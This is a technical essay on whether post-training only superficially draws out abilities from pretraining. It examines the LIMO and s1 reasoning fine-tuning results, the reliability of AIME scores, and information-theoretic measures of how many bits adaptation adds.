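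Both papers call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a base model, but Alibaba had already post-trained it, unlike the LLaMA model used for LIMA. Neither paper repeats the experiment on the untuned Qwen2.5-32B. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that starting from an instruct model is the usual practice. Among the replications it compares, only DeepSeek's own distilled models and one other series began from Qwen2.5 base models, and it cites evidence that instruct models learn more efficiently from such data.

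The solutions in LIMO and s1.1 also depended on the earlier training of the three models that generated them. DeepSeek R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning on what Muennighoff and colleagues describe as millions of samples, over several stages. QwQ-32B was also trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained only with SFT, but on 800,000 examples made with R1. Muennighoff and colleagues do not say how Google trained the Gemini model that generated the original s1 traces, so it is less certain that those traces depended on similar training.

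The score depended heavily on which model wrote the reasoning traces. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's, with the same 1,000 questions and starting model, raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team also tried Claude 3.7's traces, which worked less well than R1's. By contrast, when Ye and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 ordinary step-by-step solutions from NuminaMath, its AIME 2024 score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. They attribute the drop to the quality of the solutions. The solutions may also have been much shorter than R1's, which could have taught the model to stop before it had explored or checked anything.

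Alpaca raised the same issue on a smaller scale, because its cheap demonstrations came from an RLHF-trained assistant. Somebody had to discover that long, self-correcting reasoning works and produce a model that does it well. For R1, this took reinforcement learning, while copying the result took 26 minutes. To show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, a researcher would have to get the same gain from 1,000 traces when neither their source nor the starting model had been trained with it. Mathematicians could supply such traces by writing down their thoughts as they work.

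The experiments do establish that the student model needed very little fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues think that the ability to reason is already present after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it", and they compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The gains from half-wrong solutions, and from traces in a single branch of maths, are good evidence that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already had the ability before this fine-tuning. They can't show how much of it came from pretraining and how much from Alibaba's post-training.

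### The same data on an older model

Ye and colleagues came closest to separating these when they tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older Alibaba model with the same architecture and size, on the LIMO data.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 after tuning | MATH500 after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 9.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.3% | 95.6% |

The 54-point gap on AIME 2024 is nearly as large as the 57-point gap between LIMO's solutions and NuminaMath's on the newer model. Ye and colleagues attribute the newer model's lead to better pretraining, with more and better mathematics and code. This is probably a large part of the reason, but Alibaba also changed its post-training between the two models. Running the same test on the two untuned base models would better isolate the effect of pretraining.

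Results also depended on model size. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, training on the LIMO data brought the 3-billion-parameter model to only 2.5% on AIME 2024 and the 72-billion-parameter model to 68.3%, so a small dataset that works well at 32 billion parameters may not help at 3 billion. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports a "learnability gap" of this kind in both the Qwen and Llama families, where small models have trouble learning from the long solutions of strong teachers.

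Sun and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100 traces lowered its AIME 2024 score from 14.6% to 8.3%. However, with five passes over the data and batches of 32, that run updated the weights only about 16 times, compared with more than 150 times for the run with 1,000 traces. The model may have needed more training steps rather than more examples.

### Mathematics and instructions in pretraining

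LIMO's explanation depends on the pretraining data of recent models. Ye and colleagues report that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone. They propose that a small set of examples is enough if the model has already learned the subject and the examples show it how to apply that knowledge through extended reasoning.

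Pretraining may also supply habits of reasoning. Sun and colleagues chose Qwen partly because they cite earlier work reporting that its models already tend to verify steps, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards, while Llama models lack these behaviours. If so, training on a thousand traces full of checking and backtracking would strengthen habits Qwen already has. Testing a Llama model of similar size would show how much the recipe depends on those habits, but neither *s1* nor *LIMO* does this.

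Developers now put material into pretraining that they used to save for post-training, as AI2 did with Olmo 3. When a model has trained on many worked solutions and assistant-style answers before its official post-training starts, another 1,000 examples may only bring out what it already learned. The claim that the ability came from pretraining is then true in a weaker sense than Zhou and colleagues could have meant in 2023, when LLaMA's pretraining text was closer to an ordinary sample of the internet.

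### Checkable answers and thirty problems

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so a program can mark it. Length, headings and a confident tone earn no marks, which removes the main weakness of the preference tests that LIMA and URIAL relied on. Other maths tests are harder to mark because the same answer can take several forms, so GAIR-NLP's evaluation program uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to judge more complex answers. Matching an answer to a reference is much easier than judging an essay, but scores can still depend on how the answers are marked. For the first LIMO model, *s1* gives a MATH500 score of 94.8%, while an appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper cites 86.6%.

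The AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model attempts each problem once, a true score of 57% has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. Repeated attempts reduce the random variation in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which problems the examiners set. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that changing how many questions a processor handles at once can change one token after thousands of identical ones and lead the same model to a different answer.

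Small tests have also made the gains from reinforcement learning look larger than they are. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated several 1.5-billion-parameter models made by applying RL to an R1-distilled model. Most showed no significant improvement over the distilled model, including one with reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Two others improved modestly on the 2024 AIME, but much less convincingly on the 2025 AIME.

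A public exam can also leak into training data. Both teams searched their fine-tuning examples for wording that overlapped with the tests, but they could not search Alibaba's pretraining data, and the 2024 AIME was already online when Qwen2.5 appeared. The 2025 exam is a better test because it took place afterwards. The scores below, collected by Muennighoff and colleagues, are without budget forcing.

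| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO, first version | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 83.8 | 80.9 |

All five scored lower on the newer exam, which may simply have been harder. Leaked questions in Qwen2.5's training data would have helped s1 and s1.1 alike, so they can't explain why s1 fell by 23 points and s1.1 by only 7. Leakage may have raised some 2024 scores, but it did not produce the gains over the starting model, which also appeared on the newer exam. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern there, with near-perfect scores on medium problems and slow progress on hard ones.

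### Science questions and newer models

LIMO was trained only on math problems, yet it scores 23 points higher than its starting model on GPQA Diamond. This gain is the best sign that the examples taught a general habit of working through a problem, although published GPQA Diamond scores for LIMO's first version range from 58.1% to 66.7%, depending on who ran the test. Neither paper tests writing, advice or ordinary conversation. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek was the only group it surveyed that mixed non-reasoning examples into fine-tuning, so there is little evidence on whether a model tuned on reasoning examples alone remains a good general assistant.

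The newest model used for comparison in either paper is o3-mini, from early 2025, and a search found no direct comparison with a 2026 model. Olmo 3 Think, a newer open model with only seven billion parameters, scored 64.6% on AIME 2025, while the best s1.1 result is 50.0%, from a model more than four times the size. The test conditions were not identical, but training on a thousand examples no longer gives a competitive score on this exam.

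## Measuring how much information post-training adds

Muennighoff and colleagues think that 1,000 worked solutions activated an ability their model already had. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* treats a steady rise in maths accuracy as a sign that post-training does more than activate existing abilities. The disagreement is hard to settle without agreeing on what it means for a model to have an ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask a more measurable question: how many bits of information must a developer add to a base model for it to reach a given score? On grade-school maths, they get a large improvement by adding about 550 bytes.

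### Three undefined terms

The original hypothesis depends on the terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats", which Zhou and colleagues did not define. Suppose a base model solves 10% of a set of maths problems, and 50% after fine-tuning. A supporter of the hypothesis can say that the base model had the capability and learned to use it, while a critic can say that a model that failed nine problems in ten did not have it. If the tuned model breaks problems into steps, the supporter can call this a format and the critic can call it a skill. Another benchmark score won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the scores.

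Supporters also had three kinds of evidence, with no common unit:

- **The data view:** a few examples are enough to adapt a model, as with LIMA, s1 and LIMO.
- **The parametric view:** a developer needs to change only a small number of weights.
- **The inference-control view:** a prompt such as URIAL's works without changing any weights.

A thousand demonstrations, a million adjusted weights and a one-page prompt all seem small next to pretraining, but it isn't obvious how to compare them with each other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare them by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length.

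### Task complexity

In their framework, a task $T$ consists of a range of possible inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school maths, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the rule gives 1 point for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches it:

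$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

This program has to contain everything it needs, including any knowledge of English and arithmetic. The second version lets the program use a model's weights, $\theta$, without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference between the two, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information that the model contains about the task.

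As an invented example, suppose the shortest self-contained program that solves 90% of the problems is 10 billion bits long, and that a 5,000-bit program with access to a base model does equally well by showing the model two worked problems. The model then supplies all but 5,000 of the 10 billion bits.

The restated hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks that would otherwise be complex, a short program can get a high score out of a pretrained model:

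$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b, \quad \text{with } b \text{ relatively small and } \delta \text{ relatively high}$$

The new version avoids all three undefined terms. It is also narrower than the original, since it covers "many" tasks up to some score, while Zhou and colleagues wrote about knowledge and capabilities in general.

### Three ways to build a short program

No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, but any program that reaches the target score sets an upper bound on the shortest program's length. The team built many programs and kept the best score at each length. A program's length included the Python script and any data or weights it carried, but not standard software libraries.

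Programs of the first kind carry *compressed training examples*. They unpack the examples, fine-tune the model on them and then answer the test questions. The compression uses the model's own predictions and arithmetic coding, which takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a token the model gives probability $p$. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with 0.01 takes 6.6. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the SFT loss, so examples the model already predicts well take up little space.

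Measuring in bits makes earlier results easier to compare. If a model needed 2 bits per token on average, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. At the same rate, URIAL's 1,011-token prompt would take about 2,000 bits.

Programs of the second kind contain *small weight changes*, mostly made with LoRA. LoRA freezes a matrix of weights $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product, $AB$, is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest version trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, the 8,192 numbers take about 131,000 bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* finds that such additions can hold the essential information in post-training datasets of typical size.

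The third kind of program contains a *compressed prompt* with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. The team's version of URIAL uses an explanation and two examples.

### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, which for Olmo 3 came before AI2 added instruction data and reasoning traces.

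The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval's checkable instructions. BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Base model | Task | Program length | Approximate size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 550 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits | 150 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits | 500 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |
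| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% (best found) |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% (best found) |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% (best found) |

Before adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo 3 7B's translations scored 22.6 BLEU. Prompts generally produced the shortest useful programs, compressed training examples did best at medium lengths, and weight changes did best at the longest lengths.

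The length of the 4,358-bit program behind the 72.2% result suggests that it used a prompting script. These scripts take up 3,704 bits on their own, which would leave only about 650 bits for the prompt. That is far too little to teach arithmetic, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed. The prompt probably helped it set out its working and finish with an answer.

The last row shows how misleading an upper bound can be. Fifty billion bits is roughly enough to store all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, but the compressed GSM8K training set takes only about 30 million. A program that contained the training set and repeated the fine-tuning should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long as the bound.

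### What changes after post-training

The team repeated the measurements on the final post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores. For Olmo 3 7B, the length needed for the best score fell from 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval to about 10,000 on both. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach.

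However, post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. A program for the base model could reach 82.8% by including all the post-trained weights, about 50 billion bits, but the team found no short program that does. Their results therefore show that the base model's own best scores become easier to reach after post-training, but not that the additional 24 points on GSM8K were as easy to reach from the base model.

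Besides post-training, the comparison also includes what the team calls mid-training, in which SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 7B on another 150 billion. Both models' post-training data also included material based on the GSM8K and IFEval training sets. A model already trained on a task needs little further information to do it, so this overlap could explain part of the drop. The team acknowledges the overlap and also ran the comparison on translation and a language-inference task, but the figures above come from GSM8K and IFEval.

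### The reply on saturation

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* objects that accuracy keeps rising after the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes a target score. A task may need little information to reach 70% accuracy and much more to reach 95%. They see this in their own results, where Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a 150-kilobyte program and hardly improved with far longer ones.

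The reply is right that continued gains from more data don't rule out a large gain from a small amount. But it supports the new hypothesis better than the old one. Someone who cares about the difference between 78% and 95% can accept all the study's measurements and still say that there is important post-training left to do.

### Lambert's argument

Vergara-Browne and colleagues give Lambert the same reply, although his argument rests only partly on saturation. He agrees that base models have much unused ability, and he calls drawing it out through post-training *elicitation*. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team keeps all season while it improves the rest of the car. AI2 raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by changing only the post-training.

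Lambert objects to the word "superficial". A few thousand demonstrations can improve scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but the gains don't always carry over to harder skills. He says this is why Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. A base model can also learn to write out long reasoning through reinforcement learning on maths problems, and then do better on a wide range of reasoning tests. Lambert considers such a change in behaviour too important to call superficial, even if the ability was latent.

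Counting bits can't settle whether post-training is superficial, because a short program may still make a large difference. To some extent, the two sides are disagreeing about the word "superficial" rather than the facts. Lambert's earlier Interconnects post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, even gives the superficial alignment hypothesis as another name for his own theory, and calls the success of reinforcement learning with a few thousand problems the "ultimate endorsement" of elicitation.

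Lambert has since become more cautious. In the September 2026 edition of his book, he writes that elicitation is likely to be the correct view only for lighter post-training, not for the compute-intensive training of frontier models. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, around 5% of what it used for pretraining. By 2026, single experimental runs in research on scaling such training could take 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. Task complexity doesn't address this point either, since it measures the length of a program, not the computation needed to produce it.

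### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, defines "superficial" by where a change happens in the model. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, through many layers of processing. A final output layer, $W$, then converts $h$ into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in the base model except this layer and trained an adjustment, $\Delta W$, so that

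$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

gave predictions as close as possible to those of the chat model. The adjustment can change which words the model prefers, but not how it processes the text before that. Whatever the adjusted model gains counts as superficial knowledge, and the rest of the chat model's advantage counts as deep.

| Llama-2-7B with | GSM8K | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Most harmful rating (harmful requests) |
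|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| LIMA's demonstrations | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 7% |
| Adjusted output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Full post-training (Llama-2-Chat) | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |

Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the adjusted layer recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, and all of its gain in safety. LIMA's demonstrations made the smaller model more harmful, perhaps because they taught it to answer requests and contained very few refusals.

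One GSM8K question asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. The model with the adjusted layer correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The chat model got the right answer, $694. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that changing a model's style can get it to set out a problem properly, but that the calculation requires deeper changes.

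The adjusted layer had an advantage over LIMA and URIAL because the team trained it on the chat model's predictions for questions from the same four test collections, including 1,000 from GSM8K. The 58% figure doesn't hold for every model. With Mistral-7B, the layer recovered only about a quarter of the gain in maths.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried adjusting only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B for GSM8K, and found that other programs were shorter and more accurate. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what this layer can do. The layer also isn't small, since Llama-2-7B's has about 131 million weights, which take 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each.

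The criticism shows that the output layer is a poor place to look for short programs, but it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' finding. They ask whether post-training changes how a model processes text, while task complexity measures how much information it takes to specify the change. A small change in the early layers could take little information to specify and still change how the model processes text.

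### How firm the estimates are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score because they see no principled way to choose one. This leaves the restated hypothesis partly informal. A reader who thinks three megabytes is a lot of information can accept the measurements but reject the conclusion.

The hypothesis also requires the tasks to be complex without a pretrained model. This half remains unmeasured because the team has no practical way to estimate the shortest self-contained program. As a rough check, the team used a version of Olmo 3 7B with random weights. The best program they found for it scored 1.1% on GSM8K, so the training examples are far from enough by themselves. It scored 26.6% on IFEval, but some of that score may require hardly any language ability, since a reply can avoid commas or stay in lowercase without making sense.

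The estimates are upper bounds, so the true complexities may be much lower. Lower values would strengthen the hypothesis, but comparisons between checkpoints are less reliable because one bound may be looser than the other. The team trained its weight changes with SFT, and reinforcement learning may find changes with shorter descriptions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by adjusting very few parameters.

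| Numbers trained | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more room because the model has to absorb every detail of a demonstration, whether or not it helps with the task. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is in the reward, which provides at most one bit per attempt if answers are graded only as right or wrong. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, the total is at most 90,000 bits.

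These results don't carry over directly to base models, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training. Some of the gain may also come from learning the expected answer format, since the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K without further training in another of the team's experiments, which used a different set-up. But format is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because training 13 numbers also raised the model's average on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained.

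### Short programs can be expensive to find

Task complexity measures the length of the finished program and excludes the work of finding it. Even 26 bytes allow about $4 \times 10^{62}$ different settings, and a developer needs training data and computation to find a good one.

Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) use this difference deliberately. They train a large model without limiting how many weights change, then train a small update to imitate that model. The update fits in a few kilobytes, although producing it took a much larger training process.

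The IFEval result also depends on earlier training that the 25 million bits don't include. The test had no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues had Olmo 3 32B Think write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts and kept the correct ones. AI2 had already trained that model by reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

### What a low figure means for RLHF

A low figure is good evidence that the base model supplies most of what a task requires. It also shows that a compact adaptation exists, which a developer could easily store and share. It doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations would have been enough to find that adaptation, or that RLHF was unnecessary.

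RLHF itself adds little information by this measure. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits, and all the rankings fit in about 76 kilobytes. The three million preference pairs behind Llama-2-Chat carry at most 3 million bits if each records only which response was preferred. That is less than the 5 million bits Olmo 3 7B needed for its best GSM8K score. A full program would also need the prompts and a way to reproduce the responses, but the human judgements are a small part of it. The judgements still mattered, because contractors preferred InstructGPT's RLHF model to its SFT model.

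*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a related argument that reinforcement learning in general can only bring out behaviour already in the base model, because a long attempt may earn only a single bit of reward. The number of bits limits how many outcomes the training can choose between, but 90,000 bits still allow $2^{90{,}000}$ of them. Whether the chosen outcome is new behaviour depends on what the base model could already do, which has to be tested separately.

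Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure people's preferences, which RLHF mainly aims to satisfy. Their definition would allow it, because the score could be a win rate against a fixed assistant. Researchers could then look for the shortest programs that reach a given win rate, building some from demonstrations alone and others from preference data, and see which kind takes fewer bits or whether only one kind reaches it.
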